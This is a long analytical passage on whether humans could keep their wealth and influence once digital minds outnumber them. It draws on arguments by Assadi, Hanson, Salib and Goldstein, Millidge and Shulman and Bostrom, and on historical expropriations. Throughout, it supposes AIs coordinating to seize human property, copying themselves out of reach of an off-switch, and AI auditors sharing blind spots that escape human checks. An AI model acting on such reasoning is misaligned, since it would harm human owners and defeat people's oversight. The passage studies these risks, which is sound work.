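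Suppose each AI owns 100 and would gain 1 if they divided up all human property. The seizure is a mistake for an AI if it raises that AI's chance of losing everything later by more than about one percentage point. If humans owned so little that each AI would gain only 0.01, an increase of a hundredth of a percentage point would be enough to deter the AIs. On this reasoning, humans would be safer if they owned a tiny share of the total. But nobody knows how much a seizure would raise an AI's fear for its own property, and most objections to Assadi are reasons to think that fear might hardly rise.

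Assadi's example is Alaska, where property is worth about $1 trillion, not counting what the federal government owns. The other 49 states have enough votes to amend the Constitution and strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they leave the property alone partly out of concern for Alaskans, but mainly because seizing it would make people elsewhere wonder whether they were next, and they would work and invest less.

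The figures support his argument. American households own roughly $180 trillion, so the other states would lose from the seizure if it reduced the value of their own property by even 0.6%. But Alaskans also vote, have relatives in other states and could put up a damaging fight, so the example can't show which restraint matters most. Filan adds that other Americans are in much the same position as Alaskans, while highly productive AIs would be in a different position from humans who produced nothing.

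#### War Communism

Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the policy under which Russia's Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops and suppressed private trade between 1918 and 1921. He told Filan that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and urban wages by about two-thirds, and that the population of Moscow and Petrograd fell by almost 60%. Lenin then let peasants sell their surplus again.

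The civil war and a foreign blockade caused part of this collapse. The Bolsheviks also took property from almost everyone who had any, including farmers, so the episode is weak evidence of what happens when a state robs only one group.

Once a fixed tax had replaced the requisitions, peasants planted more, and by about 1926 farm output had recovered to near its pre-war level, although the landlords had never got their estates back. Evidently peasants were willing to work and invest without seeing the landlords repaid. From 1929 Stalin took the peasants' land too. The peasants had been in danger for years, but this had not protected the landlords, because Assadi's mechanism works only if other owners become afraid in time.

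### Hanson on law and values

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument much earlier, in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compares choosing which robots to build with choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they care less about the locals' values than about whether the locals respect property. Hanson argues that if robots kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves, human savings could buy a comfortable life in a very rich world.

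Readers objected that the robots might exterminate humans instead. Hanson answered the next day, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, with a passage he had written in 1994. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but they know that blond people, including short ones, might be next week's victims. Organizing such an attack takes a lot of effort, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. Each attack also makes the next one easier to organize, and everyone can foresee this. Victims who live and trade among the majority are harder to attack, because they hear of the plan early and can retaliate or suggest a different target. Hanson therefore wanted uploads (emulated human brains) to work, borrow and trade through the same institutions as everyone else.

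Katja Grace found a weakness in this reasoning in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. Hanson had pointed out that nobody robs retirees, but Grace replied that most people wouldn't want to, so compassion may protect retirees more than law does. Grace suggested looking at people whom many others would gladly rob, such as hated minorities, and guessed that law protects even them to some extent. But Grace warned that a seizure may frighten few people if an obvious line separates the victims from everyone else, because it can then look like a special case. On this view, humans would be safer among many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures than in a society with one law for humans and another for machines.

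### Salib and Goldstein's argument from trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AIs to have property, but for a different reason. They argue that AIs would leave humans alone because the AIs would profit from trading with them. Assadi's argument does not require AIs to want anything from humans.

Salib and Goldstein begin with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. If humans and AIs ignore each other, each side gets a payoff of 3,000. If one attacks and the other does not, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Neither side can trust a promise of peace, because no court would be left to punish the side that broke it.

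Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce. In the model, each exchange of, say, computing power for a new vaccine is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep trading indefinitely. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. That is true only if the exchanges are frequent enough. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, one exchange a year is worth only 60 in total, even if it continues forever, which is far less than the 5,000 from an attack. The two sides would need about 84 exchanges a year for peace to be worth more. Whether the AIs do better by keeping the peace therefore depends on how much they gain from trade each year compared with what they could take at once.

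As real-world evidence, Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. Both groups had something to sell, and Salib and Goldstein accept that their mechanism would fail in the long run if human labour stopped being valuable to AIs. They think it could stay valuable even if AIs were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. An AI that earns $100 an hour designing drugs would gain by paying a human $20 an hour to look after its machines, even if it could do that job faster itself.

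However, the human's wage depends on how scarce AIs are. If another copy of the AI costs 2 an hour to run and looks after the machines twice as fast as the human, nobody would pay the human more than 1 an hour. In Filan (2025), *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib also conceded that an AI too strong to fear humans would not be in a prisoner's dilemma. It would spare them only if they were worth more to it alive and trading. Assadi's argument would be more useful to humans in that position, provided the AI had other AIs to fear.

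### Drawing the line at owners who produce nothing

Filan's main objection to Assadi is that AIs could take property from everyone who no longer produced anything and leave productive owners alone, so an AI with a job would have no reason to worry.

Assadi replies with a hypothetical ranking in which humans are the least capable, followed by type A AIs, then type B, then type C. The A's can see that progress will one day make them obsolete, and that they will then live on their savings as humans do. If they helped establish that owners who are no longer useful lose their property, they would later lose their own savings under the same rule. The B's can reason the same way about the C's, and the C's about whatever comes next.

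An AI that could keep upgrading itself might not expect to become obsolete. Assadi asks why humans could not be upgraded as well, but Filan points out that engineers can design AIs to be easy to upgrade, while human brains did not evolve for that.

Assadi's second reply covers AIs that feel safe. Suppose the best AIs do 60% of the work, weaker ones do the other 40% and earn 40 a year, and all human property yields 5 a year. If the weaker AIs reacted to a seizure by demanding 15% more pay to cover their new risk, the best AIs would pay an extra 6 a year to gain 5. If they demanded only 10% more, the extra pay would be 4 and the seizure would still be profitable. Filan suggested that the best AIs could get rid of the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the hardware. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs might destroy the hardware first, and that an economy may always need small, cheap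 models for simple tasks.

The best AIs could also give the weaker ones a share of the human property. Zimbabwe's government did something similar when it gave farms to its supporters, and people who receive confiscated land have a reason to defend the confiscation.

Whether AIs would object to the seizure depends on which rule they think it sets. Every AI with savings would have reason to object to a rule that owners who no longer work lose their property, but no AI would have reason to object to a rule that humans lose theirs, since no AI can turn into a human. The AIs organizing the seizure would presumably describe it as the second rule.

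### AIs that are better at working together

Focal points matter because large numbers of owners find it hard to make and keep agreements. AIs that could do so perfectly would not need a convention that protected every owner, and could agree to divide human property among themselves.

Assadi doubts that AIs will ever coordinate perfectly. Even fully rational parties can fail to agree when they have private information or can't commit to keeping a promise. Some writers expect AIs to solve this by showing each other their code, but a neural network is hard for even its owner to interpret. AIs could also jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that would enforce their agreement, but one party might hide a back door in it.

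Assadi compares AIs that are merely much better than humans at coordinating to Amazon, and humans to a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man may never understand Amazon's contracts and software, but Amazon does not take his cart. The comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because the police would arrest Amazon's managers if they took the cart, so their restraint doesn't depend on fear for Amazon's own warehouses. Among digital minds the police would probably be AIs too, and the dispute is over whether those AIs would side with the human.

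Filan thinks the better comparison may be with animals. Assadi, following Grace, says that people don't trade with ants because ants cannot understand an offer, whereas humans will always be able to understand simple ones. Filan replies that a pig understands in some sense that it doesn't want to die, yet people eat pigs, and fear that a future AI will treat them the same way doesn't stop them. Assadi answers that animals don't themselves follow a rule against treating others this way, and that most people have never thought about being overtaken by AI, whereas AIs will certainly know that better AIs are coming.

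### One dominant AI, or many small seizures

Assadi accepts that property rights would do little against a single AI that could do everything it needed by itself, because there would be no other owners for it to frighten. Such an AI could emerge if AI research led to better AI, which then did better research, without needing more chips. Whether this feedback loop accelerates depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles, which economists call *r*. If *r* is 2, doubling the effort makes software four times as efficient, which speeds up the next round, but if *r* is 0.5, each round helps less than the one before.

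Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has been above 1 in recent AI progress. But he puts the chance of an explosion at only 5 to 10%, because the researchers would have to work with a fixed stock of chips and generate their own data. He told Filan that the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement might be 5 to 10% if governments adopted his proposal and perhaps twice that if they didn't.

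Partial expropriation is a bigger problem for human owners, as Assadi largely concedes. He regards Jefferson's plan to acquire most of the Cherokees' land as economically rational, and he expects some people to keep losing their property in wars and revolutions. He aims to show that AIs would not take everything.

A general tax could also take most human wealth without alarming AI owners. Suppose property earns 4% a year, and owners with no wages pay a yearly tax of 6% of its value. Their wealth would shrink by 2% a year even if they spent nothing, and would halve in about 34 years. AIs with jobs would not pay, and those expecting to retire could vote to change the tax before they had to pay it.

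Filan also worries that one small seizure would make the next more likely. If 200 AIs each had an independent 0.5% chance of trying, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would try. Assadi called this "somewhat concerning" but said that AIs might police each other to protect the system.

### Whether other owners took fright

Owners outside a clearly marked group have often felt safe while a government robbed that group. In October 1789, as France's National Assembly debated taking the Church's land, the priest Jean-Sifrein Maury made the same argument Assadi makes now, telling other owners that the Church's property guaranteed theirs and that they would be next. The Assembly took the land anyway, and townspeople and richer peasants bought much of it. Maury was partly right, because the state seized the estates of nobles who had fled in 1792 and defaulted on two-thirds of its debt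 in 1797.

By spring 1938, more than half of the Jewish-owned businesses in Nazi Germany had closed or changed hands, and buyers usually paid far less than the businesses were worth. Other German owners kept investing, and many competed to buy. Assadi borrows from the pastor Martin Niemöller's poem about people who did not speak out when the Nazis came for others, but Niemöller's life suggests how late the fear of being next can come. He supported Hitler at first and, by Assadi's own account, turned against the regime only when it targeted Christians of Jewish ancestry, including some in his congregation.

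The United States removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast in 1942, and many had to sell their farms and shops within days for very little. Two-thirds of those removed were American citizens, yet other citizens did not conclude that their own property was at risk.

In Uganda, nationality determined whose property was taken. In August 1972 Idi Amin gave the country's Asians, many of whom held British passports, 90 days to leave. He handed their businesses to soldiers and supporters, who were glad to take them, but by the end of the year he had widened the seizures to British-owned companies.

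Portugal's Inquisition provides better evidence for Assadi's theory. It confiscated the assets of many New Christians, merchants descended from Jewish converts. The historian Pieter Emmer, whom Salib and Goldstein quote, writes that foreigners then became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants in general, because they could not recover a loan once the Inquisition had jailed the borrower. In 1649 the king, who needed capital for the Brazil trade, exempted New Christians from confiscation. The exemption lasted only eight years, but he granted it for roughly the reason the theory predicts.

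The foreign merchants were frightened because they had lent money to the victims, or to people who might easily be next. This supports Hanson's emphasis on integration. AIs that had lent to humans, rented from them and owned companies with them would lose money if human property were seized, even if they were sure they would not be next.

Owners can also feel safe when the property taken is of a different type from their own. Japan's industrialists invested heavily in the decades after the state bought out the landlords for almost nothing. Assadi's own proposal would take valuable assets from AI companies, which currently own their models. He compares it to the abolition of slavery, which did not make Northern manufacturers fear for their factories.

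These cases probably understate how much the fear of frightening investors deters governments from seizing property, because seizures that never happen leave little record. South Africa's restraint after 1994 may be an example. But the cases do show that owners can stay calm about a seizure when race, rank, nationality or the type of asset sets the victims apart, and the difference between a human and an AI is at least as clear as any of these.

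### How slow and uneven integration has been

Assadi's argument depends on AIs entering the economy gradually, which he expects because their skills are uneven. When he wrote his essay, the best models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. He infers that AIs and humans will need each other for a long time, and that by the end of it AIs will be used to human property law.

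AIs' skills were still uneven in 2026. Salib and Goldstein point out that people remain far better than AIs at handling complicated physical objects, such as laundry that needs folding. But they don't expect this division of labour to last very long, because investment in autonomous cars, drones and other AI systems should soon make AIs better than people at some physical tasks too.

Progress is harder to call slow. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the evaluator METR, found that the length of the software tasks that AI agents could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, agents would go from one-hour tasks to tasks that take about two months of full-time work within five years. The supply of chips was also growing over that period, so the trend doesn't show that software could improve itself without more chips, and it is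 little evidence for or against Assadi's estimate of 5 to 10%. But AIs could need human partners for only a short time.

AIs have also joined the economy only as workers. They own nothing, and the companies that own them can switch off an old model when a better one arrives, so an obsolete AI has no savings to protect. Idaho and Utah have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. If human labour lost its value before any country let AIs own property, the AIs would have no property of their own to fear losing.

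## The argument that human owners would keep their wealth but lose their share

Even if AIs never took any human property, humans could end up owning a tiny part of the world because AIs' wealth grew faster. The AI researcher Beren Millidge made this argument in 2024, comparing humans to the landowners who held most of Europe's capital and controlled most of its governments before the Industrial Revolution. The landowners seemed well placed to own the factories and railways too, but over the next century or two they lost their dominance, in some countries without any violence. Millidge expects the same to happen to humans, even if they own everything when the AI boom begins. He thinks most people could still live better than they do now.

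### How ownership could slip away

Millidge's first reason is that an economic revolution creates new kinds of capital. A successful mill earned enough to pay for a second one, so many industrialists started with a small loan and never needed a landowner's money. The most valuable capital in an AI economy may likewise be something hardly anyone owns yet.

An owner who can't tell which industries will grow most could try to buy a little of everything. Index funds do this for large listed companies, but in a period of rapid change much of the growth comes from small, new private firms. By the time ordinary investors can buy the shares, the founders and early backers have made the biggest gains.

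Owners also lose value to newcomers because they don't know how much the newcomers can earn from their property. Suppose a landlord lets a riverside field to a farmer. Both know that it will yield about £50 a year after the farmer's costs, so the landlord can charge nearly £50. Then a mill owner asks for the same field, knowing that it will yield £500 a year. The landlord charges £80, thinking this a good price, which leaves the mill owner £420 to invest. Humans who leased computing power to AIs might constantly undercharge in the same way.

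Shareholders have little control over managers, who know the business better and care about it more. These differences would probably be larger with AI managers, so humans could lose control of their companies long before they lost their shares.

The argument assumes that AIs can own things and have aims of their own. If AIs faithfully served whoever owned them, human owners would be like landowners who also had loyal industrialists during the industrial revolution, and they would keep most of the share they would otherwise lose. Millidge therefore wants to prevent the creation of AIs that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves independently, at least until people can merge with the technology.

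AIs would also have to earn more than they cost to run. If companies could copy AI workers cheaply, competition might push wages down to the price of the hardware and electricity, leaving the AIs nothing to save.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose the original owners lose 1% of their share to newcomers in every round of growth. They own 99% of everything after one round and 98.01% after two. Their share halves in about 69 rounds and falls to 1% in about 459. If the economy has grown a thousandfold by then, their 1% is worth ten times as much as everything they owned at the start.

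A loss of 1% a round is large in this example because the economy grows by only about 1.5% a round, which adds up to a thousandfold increase over 459 rounds. The owners' wealth grows by just 0.5% a round, so they miss two-thirds of the growth they would need to keep pace. If they missed only 1% of that growth, they would still own 93% of everything at the end.

| Owners' growth rate, compared with the economy's | Their wealth after the economy grows a thousandfold | Their share |
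|---|---|---|
| 99% | 933 times as large | 93% |
| 90% | 501 times | 50% |
| 50% | 32 times | 3% |
| 33% | 10 times | 1% |

So the argument works only if existing owners fail to capture much of the value that growth creates, because a small loss would hardly matter. Millidge guesses that they capture less than half of it today, which would put them near the bottom of the table.

Spending has the same effect as a leak. An owner who earns returns equal to the economy's growth rate but spends half of them belongs in the 50% row, even if nobody outwits him. The Paris rentiers could live on their capital without their share shrinking only because it earned more than the growth rate. AIs might have few living costs and reinvest nearly all their returns.

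The table doesn't depend on how long the growth takes. At 3% a year, an economy needs about 234 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every year, it would need about ten years, and an owner who was slow to change investments would have very little time to notice the mistake.

### When British landowners fell behind

The historian W. D. Rubinstein counted the Britons who died worth at least £1 million. *Families, firms and the rich* (2011), a post on a history blog, reproduces his figures.

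| Year of death | Landed millionaires | Other millionaires | Landed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1809–58 | 75 | 9 | 89% |
| 1858–79 | 33 | 30 | 52% |
| 1880–99 | 32 | 59 | 35% |

The post concludes that the number of landed millionaires fell considerably, but it compares periods of unequal length, the first more than twice as long as either of the others. About three landed millionaires died every two years throughout the century. Prices were also lower in the 1890s than in the 1810s, so £1 million bought more. This looks like almost pure dilution, in which landowners stayed as rich as ever while other people caught up.

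Businessmen first overtook landowners in the middle ranks of the rich. About 2,000 businessmen made at least £3,000 a year in 1850, and about 5,000 did by 1880, twice the number of landowners with rents that large in 1873. The gap was smaller at higher incomes, with 987 businessmen and 866 landowners at £10,000 a year, and 77 and 76 at £50,000. The landowners' figures left out urban rents.

Rubinstein thought that the greatest landowners stayed ahead of the richest businessmen until 1914 or later. Scott (2021), in *The anatomy of Britain's inter-war super-rich*, used the tax authorities' list of everyone with a declared income above £50,000 in 1928/9. The Dukes of Bedford and Westminster came seventh and eighth, with £360,000 and £336,000. John Ellerman, a shipping magnate whose father had left £600, had £1,553,000. Landowners made up only 9.4% of the millionaires whose source of wealth Scott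 could identify, though in a related set of tax records they had almost 50% more income than the average millionaire.

Britain's landowners therefore lost their lead over several decades, and only after about a century of industrialization. But the economy had grown less than tenfold between 1760 and 1880, so they fell behind after far less growth than the thousandfold in the example. The 1928 ranking reflects more than dilution, because war, taxes and falling land prices had by then reduced what the landowners owned.

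### Owners of towns, mines and shares

The Grosvenors, the family of the Dukes of Westminster, owned fields west of London that became Mayfair and Belgravia. In 1819 the chancellor told an American diplomat that Earl Grosvenor was one of the four richest men in England, with a clear income of over £100,000 a year (History Today, *The Grosvenor Estate, 1677-1977*). The family paid about £17 million in estate duty after the second duke died in 1953. When the sixth duke died, it still had nearly $11 billion, mostly in the same two districts (Fortune, 2016).

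Even the Grosvenors lost part of their share, at least for a time. Their income in 1819 was about 0.03% of Britain's national income, which was then roughly £300 million. The duke's taxable income in 1928 was about 0.008% of a national income of over £4 billion. The family's income more than doubled in real terms between those years, but its share fell by about three-quarters. The 1928 figure may omit some of the family's income, but probably not enough to explain the fall.

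British landowners profited from minerals as long as the law let them. They collected a royalty on every ton of coal that others dug from under their estates, until a 1938 act bought out the royalties for about £66 million. In 1934, Parliament had already given all undiscovered oil and gas in Great Britain to the Crown, without compensation, before anyone had found much of it. Owners may therefore hold the right land for the next economy and still lose the new resource if a law takes it early enough.

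Landowners could buy shares, but often on poor terms. According to *Families, firms and the rich*, families that floated their companies often kept the voting shares and sold non-voting shares and debentures (a kind of loan) to the public. By 1896 a quarter of peers were company directors, partly because having a lord on the board helped to sell the shares. These peers received fees and dividends, but the largest new fortunes went to insiders. Scott found that about 86% of the male millionaires outside landowning played an active part in running a business. This evidence supports Millidge's points that buying into new industries is difficult and that outside shareholders are in a weak position.

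Still, Scott concludes that the richest landed families typically stayed among the very rich, often because they had begun to diversify in the nineteenth century, while the gentry and minor aristocrats suffered most. Diversifying may not fully explain this, since a duke with London rents had far more to invest than a squire with three farms, and the Swedish counts and barons stayed rich while moving further into land.

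Old landed families still made up between a fifth and a quarter of the 200 richest people in Britain in 1991, and planning law has helped them since. In 2001, land with building permission was worth over £400,000 an acre on average, while farmland sold for around £3,000. The owner of a 10,000-acre estate who got permission to build on 1% of it could make £40 million, more than the whole estate was worth as farmland.

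Scott (2020), in *Britain's inter-war super-rich, the 1928/9 'millionaire list'*, argues that the old and new fortunes were similar because both relied on scarcity. Eight industries, including tobacco, shipping and brewing, produced 42% of the millionaires but only 15.5% of all profits. Cartels, famous brands and control of pubs kept competitors out of many of these industries. If Scott is right, humans would do better to own something that AIs need and can't make more of than a small piece of everything.

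### Whether losing the share would matter

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Assadi's employer, Mechanize, accepts most of Millidge's prediction but doesn't think it has to be bad. He argues that a class can decline while its members prosper. An aristocrat who made money from railways had little reason to hold back industry to protect the aristocracy's rank. Barnett calls the equivalent for humans "peaceful disempowerment", a term that excludes any future in which AIs steal human wealth or make the planet too hot to live on.

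Barnett also makes a moral argument. People let their children grow up, become powerful and run the world, and he sees no good reason to deny the same to an AI with a sophisticated mind just because of what it is made of. One reader replied by asking Barnett for all his possessions, since Barnett could learn not to mind losing them by caring more about the new owner.

The comparison with children leaves out two serious differences. Children mostly take over as their parents age and die, while AIs could take over when the present owners still have most of their lives ahead of them. Most children also love their parents, but nobody knows whether AIs would care about the owners at all. Barnett's claim that individuals can prosper is easier to test, and Rubinstein's finding that the number of landed millionaires held steady supports it, though the claim depends on what the owners' money will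 still buy.

The writer L Rudolf L argues that capital will matter more once AI can replace human labour. Talent is hard to buy today because exceptional people are rare, hard to recognize and often unwilling to work for whoever pays most. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had much better funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX left it far behind. An AI as able as an exceptional person could be copied for anyone who could afford the chips. Newcomers with talent but no money would then have no way to overtake the rich, and the ranking of fortunes might stop changing.

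This exposes a weakness in Millidge's parallel. Millidge says industrialists got good terms because few people had their skills and many landowners had sites to rent. If anyone could copy the skills, the owners of land, chips and power stations would have the stronger bargaining position. The two writers disagree mainly about who would receive what the AIs earn. If AIs work for whoever pays for them, existing owners keep the gains and people who lived on wages lose out. If AIs keep part of their earnings, they gain wealth of their own, as the industrialists did.

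L Rudolf L also worries about humans in general. States have educated and protected their people partly because they needed workers and soldiers, and that reason would disappear. Donations from the rich could replace wages only after extraordinary growth. For 1% of American billionaires' wealth to provide $500,000 for everyone on Earth, that wealth would have to grow about 70,000-fold.

### Ten times richer and priced out

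In the comforting version of Millidge's argument, wealth is measured in things that factories can make more of. But an owner's share determines how much he can buy of anything in fixed supply. Suppose a family's income rises tenfold while the economy grows a thousandfold. If the value of land stays the same fraction of the economy, its price also rises a thousandfold. The family can buy ten times as many cars but only a hundredth as much land. If it used to spend 5% of its income renting a plot, the same plot would now cost five times its income.

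Shulman and Bostrom consider a division in which humans keep 0.01% of all resources. If humans took 0.01% of the Earth's land and divided it equally, each person would get less than two square metres, about the size of a single bed. They could trade some of their other resources for more land, but only if AIs were willing to sell it cheaply.

Growing food also takes land, roughly 0.2 hectares of cropland per person today. In a sunny place, solar panels covering half that area would generate about 30 kilowatts on average, some 300 times the power a human body uses. At 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would sell for about $8,000 a year. If AIs wanted all the power they could get, a farmer would have to outbid them for the land, and food prices would have to cover the rent. A family that had become ten times richer might be able to afford that, but not if the rent kept rising with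 the economy.

Grain from the American prairies lowered the rent of British farmland, which is a good reason to doubt that land must become so expensive. AIs might likewise expand into deserts, the sea or space, where they would compete less with people. Millidge regards this as a crucial uncertainty, because humans' long-term survival may depend on how much AIs want the same resources and whether they find it easier to expand elsewhere.

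People who already owned their land would escape rising rents but not rising taxes. Suppose a family owns a plot worth 100, has an income of 100, and pays a land tax of 1% a year. The tax is 1. After the thousandfold expansion, the plot is worth 100,000 and the tax is 1,000, which is ten times the family's income. A company running several hundred racks of computers on the same plot could pay easily. The family would have to sell, even though nobody had confiscated anything and the law treated every owner alike. The Californio ranchers who fell behind on their taxes were in much the same position.

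The family could sell most of the plot and live on a corner of it. They would be rich but have little space. They might also borrow against the land to pay the tax, as long as lenders expected the price to keep rising.

California homeowners faced a mild version of this problem in the 1970s and solved it by voting. House prices rose so fast that some could no longer afford the tax on homes they had owned for years. In 1978 nearly two-thirds of voters approved Proposition 13, which cut the tax to about 1% and limited the yearly rise in a home's taxable value to 2% until its owner sold it. Homeowners could do this because they were a large part of the electorate.

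## Which historical protections humans would have among digital minds

California's homeowners could protect their houses by voting because there were so many of them. Humans in a small minority would need other protections. Past groups relied on rare skills, control of something vital, foreign backers, the ability to leave, education, family ties or shared courts, and each worked only under certain conditions.

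### Skills and vital assets

England's gentry kept their land partly because a king would have struggled to find anyone who could run it as well as they did. A skill protects its owner only while the majority can't quickly train or build a replacement. Humans' most valuable remaining skill may be checking AIs' work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that when one AI audits another, the two may share blind spots. If an auditor of the same type misses nine-tenths of an AI's mistakes and a human misses half, the human is the better auditor, even if the AI is far better at the work itself.

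But according to the same paper, the supply of capable checkers is likely to shrink, because AI is taking over the junior jobs in which people gain experience. Digital minds could also build auditors with different blind spots. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told 80,000 Hours that humans might become too much trouble to employ at any wage, just as employers today wouldn't want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour.

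White South Africans had a different kind of protection, because a party they supported could expect to run schools and clinics in the Western Cape. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that ordinary people have a similar hold over every modern state, which needs their taxes and their work as officials, soldiers and police. Humans would probably also start out owning the land, chips and power stations that digital minds need. But owning a power station gives people little leverage if digital minds run and guard it. Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, cites the Canadian truckers who blocked the capital for weeks to protest a vaccine rule, and expects that future protesters won't have any trucks.

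An off-switch would give humans more direct control. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that existing law would let humans keep one even over AIs with legal rights, because courts already balance one person's rights against another's and require a fair procedure. But the switch would work only if digital minds could not copy themselves to other hardware. Humans might also be unwilling to use it if hospitals and food supplies depended on the same machines.

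### Foreign protectors and ways out

Irish landlords and many Kenyan settlers got a good price for their land because a rich outside government helped pay it. An outside protector has to be richer or stronger than the new majority and have a reason to help. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects AI to spread at different speeds under different political systems, so states that humans still ran might protect people elsewhere for a time. But a state that held back from using AI would probably fall behind in wealth and weapons and be a weak protector by the time anyone needed it.

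Some AIs might act as protectors instead. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* describes a hypothetical group of monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a growing city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for them, and these monkeys would surely do better than the others. But their representatives would still have to win against people who wanted the forest, and the monkeys could not tell whether they had been offered a good deal.

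Settlers in Algeria could escape to France, and Kenyan settlers who sold could take their money abroad. If digital minds outnumbered humans in every country, humans would have no similar refuge, but the digital minds might leave Earth. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, points out that the Earth is a negligible part of the solar system's resources. It receives about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so a spacefaring civilization would lose almost nothing by leaving it to humans.

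Duvenaud asks who would make that deal. A united government might set aside a forest for monkeys, but if the city grows piecemeal, a household next to the trees still gains by clearing another plot. He therefore thinks a stable outcome requires strong global coordination, which could itself lock in a bad arrangement. Wiblin replies that the parties might jointly build an AI, inspect it, and then have it enforce their agreement. Duvenaud agrees that coordination should become easier, but fears that humans will have lost their influence by then.

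### Education, family ties and culture

The grandchildren of China's landlords recovered because the new economy rewarded education. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) mentions Japan's samurai, whose skill with swords was no match for conscripts with rifles. Many later became officials, teachers and police officers because they were literate and the new state needed literate people. Carvalho doubts that humans could make a similar move, because AI competes with them in the mental work that displaced workers used to turn to. People who expect to lose to AI may also stop learning, which would make them easier to replace.

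Assadi suggests that education might regain its value if people could upgrade themselves. Otherwise, as Duvenaud points out, people who lost their savings could not rebuild them by working, and relatives could not help if every human family had lost its property at once.

Isabel Moctezuma's heirs married into the Spanish nobility, so their in-laws belonged to the ruling group. Humans and software can't have children together, though people who uploaded their brains might keep ties to both sides. Shulman and Bostrom note that people may be closer to an AI assistant or adviser than to human strangers on the other side of the globe. People have already become attached to AIs. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back. But this example shows only humans' attachment to an AI, and human owners would need AIs to be attached to them.

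Digital minds might care about human culture because they learned from human writing. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would last. Until now, beliefs that badly harmed the people who held them have tended to die out with those people, but a culture that spread among machines would not face this limit. Human culture might flourish and still have little influence, as they think has happened to many Indigenous cultures in North America. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, replies that humans would shape culture as long as they had most of the money to spend on it. If so, human culture can't do much to protect human wealth, because its influence would depend on that wealth.

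### Shared courts

California's courts were fairly lenient towards Mexican land claims, and many Americans held similar claims. Salib and Goldstein, like Assadi, hope that digital minds with contracts and savings would likewise want courts that treat every owner reliably. For this to protect humans, the digital majority would need to hold its property under the same rules as humans, and humans would need to be able to use the courts.

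Kulveit and colleagues warn that if AIs write and interpret the law, it may become too complex for people to follow without an AI's help. Humans would then be like the Māori owners in the Native Land Court, who had to defend their land under a system others had designed. Legal help could be much cheaper than it was for the Californios, since an AI lawyer might cost almost nothing. But a client who couldn't understand the case would struggle to tell whether the lawyer was on their side.

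A rule of equal treatment could also hurt humans. Duvenaud suggests that digital minds might regard special protection for humans as prejudice, and that campaigning for such protection could become effectively illegal. A court that faithfully applied the equal treatment rule would strike down a tax exemption for human homes.

### A majority built to protect human owners

No past group could choose the character of the people who would outnumber it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that have good lives and want to uphold the norms and institutions that protect humans. These minds would also design later generations to want the same.

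One proposed division would leave humans 0.01% of resources, which ordinary people might find at least 90% as good as receiving everything. The rest would go to digital minds that turn resources into well-being very efficiently, so someone who wanted the greatest total well-being would find the division 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. If the two sides fought instead, each with an even chance of taking everything, each could expect only half of its best outcome, so both should prefer the compromise. Humans would do better to fight only if they had more than a 90% chance of winning. But humans would need a much larger share of the Earth than of everything else, since 0.01% of its land would give each person a plot the size of a bed.

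Shulman and Bostrom compare humans in this future to groups that many people find it acceptable to protect despite the expense: the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. The elderly are a poor match because they vote and have younger relatives, and because most people expect to grow old themselves. The Royal Family is a closer match, since almost nobody expects to become royal, but Parliament could stop paying for it. Efforts to protect white rhinos have had mixed results. Southern white rhinos recovered from fewer than 100 to many thousands, but only two northern white rhinos were left by 2018.

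The plan would also need limits on copying. If every mind received an equal basic income from a fixed budget, and the digital population doubled every year, each payment would soon be too small to feed a human. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who creates a new mind might have to set aside enough money to support it, and that anyone who copies themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. They think such rules could be fair because human societies would presumably adopt them if people could reproduce this way.

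#### Whether creators may design consent

Even if the arrangement is fair, it may be wrong to design minds so that they agree to it. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Michael Sandel, who have criticized the genetic engineering of children. A child who is taught to respect the old can still argue back, whereas engineering that attitude before birth would bypass the child's own judgement.

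Shulman and Bostrom offer two replies. First, parents can leave a child's natural starting point alone, but programmers have to give a digital mind some set of preferences. Second, an engineered child might have deeper desires that conflict with the implanted one, whereas programmers might be able to build a digital mind without such conflicts, or give it only a mild preference for respecting humans.

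The first reply shows that someone has to choose a digital mind's character, but not that creators may choose whatever benefits them. A slaveholder who could design contented slaves would also have to choose their character, but their contentment would not make slavery fair. The second reply depends on how precisely programmers can shape a mind.

### How reliably training shapes values

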